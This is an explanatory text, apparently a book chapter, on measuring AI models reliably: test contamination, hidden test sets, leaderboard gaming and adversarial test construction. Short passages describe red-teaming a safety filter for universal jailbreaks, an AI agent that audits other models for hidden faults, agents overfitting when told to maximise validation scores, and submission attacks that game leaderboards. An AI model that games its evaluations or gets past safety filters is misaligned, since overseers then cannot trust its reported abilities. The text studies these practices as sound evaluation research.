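Adding conditions to a familiar problem makes the familiar solution wrong. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. The harder version lowers the rate again after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill above $10, which brings the price down to $18. A model that repeated the familiar steps would still answer $31. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did as well on the harder problems as on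 the simpler ones, while the small models' scores fell by about half. But the harder problems also require more steps, which may be why the small models did worse.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models could not reason logically and were imitating solutions from their training data. Other researchers have since questioned this explanation and the size of the drops in accuracy.

### Whether the drop could be chance

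Most models scored lower on the problems with new names and numbers, but many of the differences were small. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 new scores with its score on the original 100 problems, and found a significant difference for nearly all the models whose distributions they plotted. Their test treated the original score as exact, even though it comes from only 100 problems. Gemma2-9b scored 87% on those problems, and the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small suites, runs from 79.0% to 92.2%. The model's score on the new versions, 79.1%, is just inside that interval.

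When Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, allowed for the uncertainty in both scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a general decline when they looked at groups of seven models together. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but disagree that extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument.

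Treating the two sets of problems as unrelated samples also has a cost, because it ignores that each new problem has an original with the same structure. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and used a mixed model that gives every template its own difficulty:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t.$$

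Here $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ is the difficulty of template $t$. The coefficient $\beta_1$, which measures the effect of using a new version, was significant for eight of the 20 models, including Gemma2-9b. With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance if new versions made no difference to any model.

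To control for sampling error, an evaluator should compare each edited item with its original and treat all versions of one problem as a group. To learn how a model handles other kinds of problem, the evaluator can add new templates or write new problems in the same style, as in GSM1k.

### Whether the edited problems were harder

A real drop in score may still come from harder arithmetic rather than from reliance on irrelevant cues. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template Mirzadeh and colleagues used as an illustration could not generate the original problem, which involves 62 toys, because the template draws a number between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller, more natural ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole set.

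Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic of two models and found that they added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. However, small error rates add up over several steps, and weaker models make more mistakes.

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new problems generally contain larger numbers. They measured the load of a problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in it,

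$$\gamma = \sum_{n}\log_{10} n,$$

and included $\gamma$ in their statistical model. For four of the eight models, the effect of new versions was then no longer significant. They also changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2 did worse on new versions when it solved problems in words, but not when it wrote a short program and let a computer do the arithmetic. This suggests that Phi-2 could find the right steps but made mistakes in calculating. For only two models, Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7B, did the researchers find no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

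The reanalysis covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, none of them recent. But its results show how to control for difficulty. An evaluator can draw new values from the same range as the originals, and either give the system a calculator or test its arithmetic separately.

### Whether the irrelevant clause was irrelevant

Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on the original problems, a drop that sampling error and larger numbers cannot explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

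A reader might reasonably wonder why a problem mentions that some kiwis are small if their size doesn't affect the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested whether models were guessing that such details were meant to matter. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and kept only 117.

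With all the clauses included, accuracy fell sharply, much as it had in the original study. On the 117 problems that passed the audit, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0 to 2 points lower with the clauses than without them, a difference that chance could explain. With so few problems, a real fall of three or four points could easily go unnoticed, but a 32-point fall like GPT-4o's in 2024 could not.

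This is good evidence that these models can ignore clauses that plainly don't matter. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity caused the whole original drop, because the audit may have removed fair problems too. The audit rejected a clause saying that some bags used to contain 8 kg each last season, but accepted one saying that a worker took three unpaid days off in an earlier month, although both describe the past and most readers would ignore them. When Opus 4.6 did the audit instead, it accepted 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 had accepted 12%. Clauses that one AI model easily recognises as irrelevant may also be easy for other AI models to ignore.

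At least one of the original errors is hard to attribute to ambiguity. A problem gives the current prices of some school supplies, asks what Liam should pay now, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

People should therefore judge the edited items without seeing how any model answered them. If several careful readers disagree about the right answer, the item can't show that a model is wrong. Ivanova and colleagues also suggest telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. If the instruction restores its score, the model probably can do the mathematics but misunderstood what was being asked. The shop's customers won't add such an instruction to their requests, so the manager should also know how the system does without it.

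### Rewording questions with an AI model

Having an AI model write the edits saves time but can bias the results. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions in two ways. The paraphrases used different words for the same question, and the indirect versions described people or things by a property or event instead of naming them. Across six models, average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. On law and ethics questions, the indirect wording lowered average accuracy by almost 20 points.

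Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as reliance on familiar wording, but the evidence is weak. Each subject had only about 17 questions. The average fall for the indirect versions is 7.0 points in their results by model but 11.5 points in their results by subject, although both summarise the same experiment. The indirect versions may also require extra knowledge, since the model has to work out who or what the question describes. An evaluator could check this by asking the model, in a separate question, to identify the person or thing described.

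GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written, while four of the other five models did worse on them. This might be chance, or a model may find its own wording easier. The evaluator can avoid this problem by having people write the edits, or by using several AI models and comparing how each one does on its own edits and on the others'. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model also included in the experiment, scored only 29% on the original questions, little better than guessing among four options. Its small fall of 3.2 points on the indirect versions is therefore not a sign of robustness.

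### When people fail the same items

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a pupil who understood the mathematics would do just as well if the names in a problem changed. Ivanova and colleagues reply that people also make mistakes when the numbers change, for example by miscopying one. Neither group tested people on the edited problems.

To check whether an edit changed a problem's difficulty, evaluators can give both versions to people who can do the task, with different people answering each version so that nobody sees the same problem twice. If their accuracy falls as much as the model's, the edit probably made the problem harder or less clear. If only the model's accuracy falls, it is more likely that the model relied on a shortcut.

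The shop could give its clerks the same test. Suppose they correctly decide 98% of the original requests but only 90% of the blender requests, because some of them skim the message and miss the second half. A system that falls from 98% to 90% may be making the same mistake, whereas one that falls to 5% is probably matching words. But the comparison only helps to explain the failures. A system that wrongly pays one blender request in ten costs the shop money even if the clerks would have paid the same requests.

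### Cues that affect the model but not the answer

As Vandenburgh points out, a model can rely on the wrong features and still perform reliably. Swapping the letters on the X-rays, for example, directly showed only that the model's odds changed. The diagnosis changes only if the odds cross the threshold for reporting Covid.

The evaluator should count how many decisions change when an irrelevant cue is edited. A pair passes if the system answers both versions correctly, even if the edit makes it less confident. The evaluator should also try the edit on borderline cases, where a small change in confidence is most likely to change the decision. Suppose a shop's system is 99% confident that it should refund a request containing "unopened", and 90% confident after the shop changes the word to "still sealed". It approves both versions, but the odds have fallen from 99:1 to 9:1, a factor of 11.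 If the edit has the same effect on a borderline request that the system would approve with 70% confidence, its confidence falls to about 17%, and it denies a refund that the customer is owed.

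## Building new and hidden test sets

New test items can reveal an inflated score even if nobody knows its cause, because memorising the old items or tuning a system to them helps much less on new ones. Editing an old item shows whether a system relies on a cue that somebody already suspects. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models (pretrained but not fine-tuned) on 20 benchmarks. Some models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving those items no credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the models' ranking.

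Evaluators can get items that a system has not seen in four main ways:

| Design | What it protects against | Main cost | How it wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new set built by the old recipe | Memorised items and tuning to the old set | People must write or collect items of matching difficulty | It ages like the old set once it is public |
| Items dated after training ended | Copies of the items in the training data | Somebody must keep supplying new items, and scores from different dates are hard to compare | Later models train on later data |
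| A private set | Copies of the items on the web | Outsiders cannot check the items | Each reported score reveals a little about the items |
| Items generated by a program | Memorised answers | The items vary only in ways the program allows | Developers can practise on the same templates |

None of the four stops a developer from training on other items from the same source, which can raise scores on unseen items too.

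### Rebuilding two image tests

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny pictures in ten classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

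Every model did worse on the new pictures. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the best CIFAR-10 model's fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

A drop like this can have three causes. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be its error rates on all the pictures that the old and new procedures could have produced. Then

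$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_D - L_S) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_{S'} - L_{D'}).$$

The first term is overfitting to the old test set, the second is a difference in difficulty between the old and new sets, and the third is chance in which pictures were drawn for the new set. With 10,000 pictures, chance rarely accounts for more than about one point, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

Results from one model can't separate overfitting from difficulty, so Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Researchers had tuned the later models more heavily to the old pictures, so overfitting should have made those models lose the most on the new ones. In fact they lost the least. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new set was roughly

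$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%,$$

which means that each point gained on the old set was worth 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest of their candidate pictures.

This method detects overfitting that grows over time, but it would miss overfitting that affects every model equally. Still, later work also found little overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public ranking. A final ranking, based on a separate test set used only once, decides the winner. A comparison of the two rankings showed little sign of substantial overfitting.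 A reconstruction of SQuAD, a reading test, showed no overfitting from reuse of the original test set.

### A second set of school mathematics problems

A language model's training data may also have included the test items. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from AI, and called the set GSM1k. They matched the number of solution steps to GSM8K and discarded candidate problems until the sizes of the answers matched too, which reduces the risk that harder arithmetic explains a drop in scores.

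They also checked the difficulty in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K came out did about equally well on both sets.

Each check is fairly weak alone. The second check, for example, involved 14 people and could easily miss a 10% difference in difficulty. The results of the main experiment are better evidence that the sets were equally hard. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, while other models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k. If the new problems had been much harder, the leading models should have done worse on them too.

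Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at nearly every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorisation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models may have had no gap because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K. They favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

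A model can score lower on a new test set and still have the ability being tested. Phi-2 did 6% worse on GSM1k but solved more than half of the problems.

### Dated and generated items

Evaluators can also wait for other people to write new items. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems with their release dates, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its training data ended. ArxivRollBench, described in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025), comes out in dated editions, such as 2025a and 2026a. Its tasks are putting passages in order, filling in gaps and predicting what comes next.

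The relevant date is the end of the last stage of training, which may be much later than the end of pretraining. Developers who know which subjects a test covers can also train their models more on those subjects, even if the questions are new.

A model may do worse on newer items because they are harder. The evaluator can check this by comparing the model with others, as ConStat does. An older model whose training ended before any of the items came out is a good choice, because it can't have seen them.

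A program can avoid the wait by generating a new version of each problem for every test and using each version only once. Zhang and colleagues point out that such programs mostly change the numbers, so they cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

### What a hidden test gives away

The shop could keep its 100 requests secret and tell suppliers only their scores. Alder then couldn't train on the requests, but it could still use its scores to choose between versions of its system.

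Suppose Alder submits 20 versions, each of which would decide 90% of all requests correctly. One such version has a 5.8% chance of scoring 95 or more. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-0.058)^{20} \approx 0.70.$$

The best of the 20 versions will score about 95 on average. If Alder reports only that score, the manager will think the system is right 95% of the time, when it is right 90% of the time. She can correct this by testing the chosen version once on new requests, where its expected score is 90.

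Alder could gain more by using each score to decide what to submit next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no ability to do the task. The attacker submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits the most common answer to each item among the kept lists. Each kept list tends to match the hidden answers slightly better than chance, and taking the majority answer combines these small advantages. With 100 random lists and 100 refund decisions, the final list would get about 70 decisions right, but the method would still do no better than guessing on new requests.

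The gain from this attack grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden items. Kaggle limited how often teams could submit and rounded the scores it released, but the rounding was much too fine to stop the attack.

### Limiting what each score reveals

Blum and Hardt propose a method called the Ladder, which reports only clear improvements:

1. Choose a step size, for example two points.
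2. Score the new submission on the hidden items.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than the step size, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

If the best published score is 90 and a new version scores 91, the supplier sees 90 again, but if the next version scores 94, the supplier sees 94. Random lists soon stop raising the best published score, so an attacker learns little from submitting more of them. With a suitable step size, the error in the best published score is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which grows much more slowly with $k$ than $\sqrt{k/n}$ does.

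Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the step size automatically, using the standard error of the difference between submissions. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the resulting ranking was very close to Kaggle's own, even though the method hides small improvements.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed a reusable holdout for analysts who want to check many results during their work. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) calls the algorithm Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program, which works as follows:

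1. The analyst asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a system.
2. The program calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, for example one point plus some random noise, the program returns the training figure.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
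5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

When the figures agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. When they disagree, the noise keeps any single held-out item from influencing the answer much. The analyst can therefore ask a great many questions, as long as few of the results are overfitted. The usual alternative is to fix every analysis in advance, which Hardt, in *The reusable holdout* (2015), considers too restrictive for most modern data analysis.

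The formula behind the mathematical guarantee requires about 55 million held-out items for 100 questions, a budget of ten, and a 95% chance that every answer is within five points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so the real requirement is lower, but nobody could apply this guarantee to a suite of 100 requests.

### Why reuse has done less damage than expected

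In theory, years of tuning to the same test sets could have made their scores almost meaningless. Blum and Hardt suggest one reason this has not happened. Researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best in effect follow the Ladder, even if they see every score.

Reusing a test set also inflates scores less when the models are similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that image classifiers get many of the same pictures right and wrong, so one is less likely to come out ahead by luck. If all 20 of Alder's versions failed the same ten requests, each would score 90, and picking the highest score would not inflate the result.

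A third explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe, so they contain little information about particular test items. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that do machine learning research. On eight tasks, one agent developed models using scores from a validation set (items used to choose between models). A second agent received the training data and a description of the winning method in at most 32 tokens. It had no access to the validation set or the first agent's code, but it largely matched the first agent's results.

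In another experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. It did as well as it had with full scores, or better. This kind of feedback also limits how far a score can be wrong. If there are $N$ possible sequences of replies, the agent can end up with at most $N$ different models. The chance that the score of any of them on $n$ items is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most

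$$2N e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 5,000 validation items, 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, the margin of error for the seventh improvement is about 4.7 points. With the shop's 100 requests instead of 5,000 items, it is 33 points. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but this isn't guaranteed.

Overfitting was common when the researchers gave the agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For 38 of 102 models, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. These gains disappeared when another agent worked from a short description of the method. The earlier good results therefore depended partly on how the agents used the validation set.

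Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) examines what benchmarks can reliably measure. In an article of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks are useful to science mainly for ranking models, because rankings carry over to new data far better than scores do. Researchers built ImageNot, a data set that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

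Hardt does not expect rankings of language models to be this stable, because some models were trained on more test-like material than others. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. If a ranking combines many tasks, adding weak models can also change the order at the top.

Leaderboards that report many scores may also be easier to overfit. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that if users can weight tasks differently, many more submissions can count as best at something, and each one reveals new information. They attacked copies of four language model benchmarks by submitting programs that send each question to one of two models, then combining these programs by majority vote.

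One form of leaderboard revealed a submission's overall score only if it set a new record. Another revealed a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The attack came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials with the second form and 49% with the first. It took 2,048 submissions on LiveBench, whose creators regularly replace its questions, and 32,768 on each of the other test suites. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

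Deliberately tuning a model on the test set can change its ranking. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites a case in which a single model tuned this way reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, has no fixed questions to leak. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

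*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the Arena and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of these creates the same bias as choosing the best of Alder's 20 versions.

To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

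LMArena, which runs the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the confidence intervals for the two identical models overlapped, so the difference in their scores could be chance. That is correct, but a company can still gain from a chance difference if it can publish the higher of the two scores.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. The paper says in one passage that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that 20 variants raised it by about 50. LMArena replied that such results depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's share of votes against an equal rival from 50% to less than 52%. It also said that this advantage disappears as new votes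 come in.

New votes correct for luck, but readers still can't see how many variants a company tried or how the others scored. The software developer Simon Willison made this objection to the Arena's first reply, which he thought had avoided the paper's most interesting point. LMArena has since said it will mark a model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes if the developer tested more than ten models in parallel. Singh and colleagues want every score published and the number of private variants limited to, for example, three at a time.

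"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that companies can train on the prompts they collect through Chatbot Arena. It estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In its experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself.

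Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### Who gets to see a private set

A private test set is less private from a company whose model is tested through its online service, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues tested models this way with GSM1k and kept back some extra problems in case the others leaked.

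ARC-AGI, a suite of visual puzzles, divides its evaluation puzzles into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. The organisers use the semi-private set to test commercial models through the developers' online services, and they keep the private set for competition entries that run without internet access. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, has 120 puzzles in each set. If the public and semi-private sets are equally hard and a commercial model does much better on the public one, its developer may have tuned it to the public puzzles.

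A sponsor's access to a test also matters. The research institute Epoch AI worked with more than 70 mathematicians to create FrontierMath, a set of several hundred research-level mathematics problems. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), people later learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions. Epoch AI and OpenAI said that a verbal agreement prohibited OpenAI from training on them, and that Epoch AI was holding back 50 problems for independent testing.

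A developer that promises not to train on the problems can still use them to choose between versions of a model. Comparing a model's score on the 50 held-back problems with its score on the others is a rough check for both training and selection. For a model that solves half of the held-back problems, the standard error is about seven percentage points. Even if Epoch AI knew the model's score on the other problems exactly, the comparison would miss a ten-point advantage on them about 70% of the time.

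Evaluators can reduce these doubts by running the test themselves. In a trial described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch AI entered the problems into a mathematics system and collected its answers, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The system solved 23 of the 48 non-public problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath (Wilson interval 34% to 62%). Unlike the models in most other FrontierMath tests, it had no limit on its computing.

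A private test can also become less useful because systems learn to solve it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the best model on FrontierMath in September 2025 was GPT-5, with 24.83%. A year later models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). At that level, the remaining problems can barely distinguish the best models, and mistakes in the answer key matter more.

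### The cost of secrecy

Outsiders can't check for those mistakes if they can't read the questions. GSM1k shows how many there may be. Its writers drafted 2,108 problems, and other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The researchers threw out 689 problems, about a third, because the two answers differed. In some cases the second solver may have been wrong, but a private set with less careful checks could easily contain many faulty items.

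*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluator" for any organisation that hides part of its evaluation, including Chatbot Arena. Anyone relying on one has to trust its choice of questions, its grading and its dealings with the companies it tests. An evaluator can offer some evidence that it deserves this trust by publishing a random sample of the questions, letting an independent expert inspect the rest, and releasing the whole set once it is no longer useful. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

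### Publishing a test that models cannot learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes a way to publish a test without revealing the text of its questions. As a language model reads a question, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses to write the answer. The benchmark's creators would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the keys and values, another list of numbers for the last token, and the answer in plain text. The anchor model can generate an answer from these numbers, but ordinary training requires the question's tokens.

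The proposal sets three requirements for the published form:

- Nobody should be able to recover the questions at a reasonable cost.
- A model should give about the same answers as it would to the original text.
- Evaluators should be able to translate the numbers for use with other models.

The third is difficult because each model has its own internal numbers. The proposal relies on evidence that different models represent text in similar ways, and on methods for converting one model's numbers into another's. A model could get a low score because the conversion lost information.

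The first requirement is also hard to meet with the format as described. In a standard language model, the keys and values in the first layer depend only on the token and its position, so someone with the anchor model's weights could compute them for every token in the vocabulary, find the ones that match, and recover the question. The creators would have to hide or alter the early layers, and then show that models still give the same answers. Even if they succeed, outside experts could not read most of the questions to check them for mistakes.

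## Searching deliberately for failures

The shop can estimate how often the system fails by testing it on a random sample of requests. The manager could instead ask a clerk to try to write requests that the system will get wrong. That would show whether failures exist close to the cases the system gets right, and how much work it takes to find one.

Suppose the clerk writes 40 requests in an afternoon and the system gets 12 of them wrong. The manager shouldn't expect it to fail on 30% of tomorrow's requests, since most customers aren't trying to make it fail. But the clerk may have found a kind of failure that occurs in only 0.1% of use, which a random sample of 300 requests would miss about 74% of the time. If the clerk found it in ten minutes, a customer who wants an undeserved refund could probably find it too.

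### Writing items to fool a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to write items against a model in three rounds. The task was natural language inference, as in HANS. Each round went as follows:

1. A writer receives a short passage and a target answer, such as "definitely correct".
2. The writer composes a statement for which that answer is right, hoping that the model will give a different one.
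3. If the model answers correctly, the writer sees its probabilities and tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
4. If the model is wrong, two other people check the item, and a third settles any disagreement between them.
5. The researchers put some of the confirmed failures into a test set, train a stronger model on the other items, and start the next round.

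They also recorded how much effort this took. The table covers passages from Wikipedia, which all three rounds used.

| Round | Confirmed failures (% of items written) | Average tries per passage | Average seconds per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3 | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 337 |

The models became harder to fool, although the time per failure stopped rising after the second round. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to three more tasks on a public website. Across the four tasks, between 33% and 44% of items were confirmed failures.

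*Humanity's Last Exam* is a more recent example, with 2,500 questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts reached human review.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished suite and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these low scores are partly by design. The questions were chosen because models in 2024 answered them incorrectly, and later models do better on them. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.5 correctly answered 45.6% of a 513-question subset, with a second model checking its work.

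### Filtering out the easy items

Humanity's Last Exam filters new questions as people submit them, but filtering can also make an existing suite harder without new items. One such method, AFLite, uses a model called the adversary to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and removes the items that most of them get right. It repeats this until a round removes few items. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted AFLite for test items and found that the first round often removed more than half of them.

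### Red teams and automated auditors

A red team attacks a system as a determined opponent would. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of a filter around one of Anthropic's models. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to most of a list of forbidden questions. None found one. Anthropic then opened a later version to the public for about a week, and one participant succeeded.

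An AI model can also do the searching. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built an agent from Claude Haiku 4.5 that questions another model and tries to work out what is wrong with it. The agent can write about 25,000 tokens before it must name ten possible faults. It identified the fault in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model writes many varied openings for the target model to continue. Some tools lowered the success rate, including one that adjusts the target's internal activity to make it more honest (22.3%).

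### Whether such items allow a fair comparison

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting items that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Suppose Alder's system decides 90% of requests correctly, a rival system from Cedar decides 80% correctly, and the two make their mistakes independently. If the staff keep only requests that Alder's system gets wrong, it will score 0% and Cedar's will score 80%. The worse system scores higher because the suite leaves out the requests that only Cedar's system gets wrong. Developers could therefore move their system up such a ranking by changing which mistakes it makes, without reducing the number.

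Selecting failures also removes the kinds of requests that the adversary already handles well. If Alder's system never misreads a purchase date, the suite will contain no requests that depend on reading the date correctly, and a new system that ignores dates won't lose any points for it. The remaining requests may be very different from the ones customers send.

Phang and colleagues tested how serious this is, using 18 models and four language data sets. On MNLI, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. The ranking changed from one adversary to another, and nearly every model fell several places on items filtered against itself. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the scores are so close that a few items can change the order.

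The filter also favoured items that human annotators had disagreed on. Some of these may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled.

Kiela and colleagues accept that items can depend too heavily on one model. They suggest that writers work against several models at once, and that evaluators keep the items from earlier rounds and also report results on naturally collected items. They also argue that worst cases matter more than average ones for a system in a critical role. Phang and colleagues expect that using several adversaries would make the comparison fairer, but do not expect it to remove the bias towards disputed items.

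Bowman and Dahl themselves see a place for contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in different systems. The shop could give the same clerks an hour with Alder's system and an hour with Cedar's, in random order, and count the different kinds of failure they find in each. That way, neither system would determine which items the other faced. The shop would still need a random sample to compare how often the two fail in ordinary use.

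### Why hard items often have wrong answers

Selecting questions that a model fails raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and a model answers 80% of the other questions correctly but never matches a wrong key. Out of every 100 questions, it fails 19 with a correct key and all 5 with a wrong key, so wrong keys make up 21% of the selected questions. This share is larger when the model is better.

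Many items in Humanity's Last Exam appear to be faulty. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions and could confirm only 668 as they stood. They repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of these had wrong answers, since the defects also included missing information and faulty notation.

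Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised suite. They gained 30 to 40 points on average on items where the original question or answer was wrong. Human experts made the final decisions about revisions, but the reviewers used models' answers to help find and repair mistakes. This could have biased some of the new answers towards what models tend to say.

Evaluators should check the reference answer for every item they select because a model failed it. They should also check the reference answers for some items it passed, or they will correct only the mistakes that lowered its score.

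### When a search finds nothing

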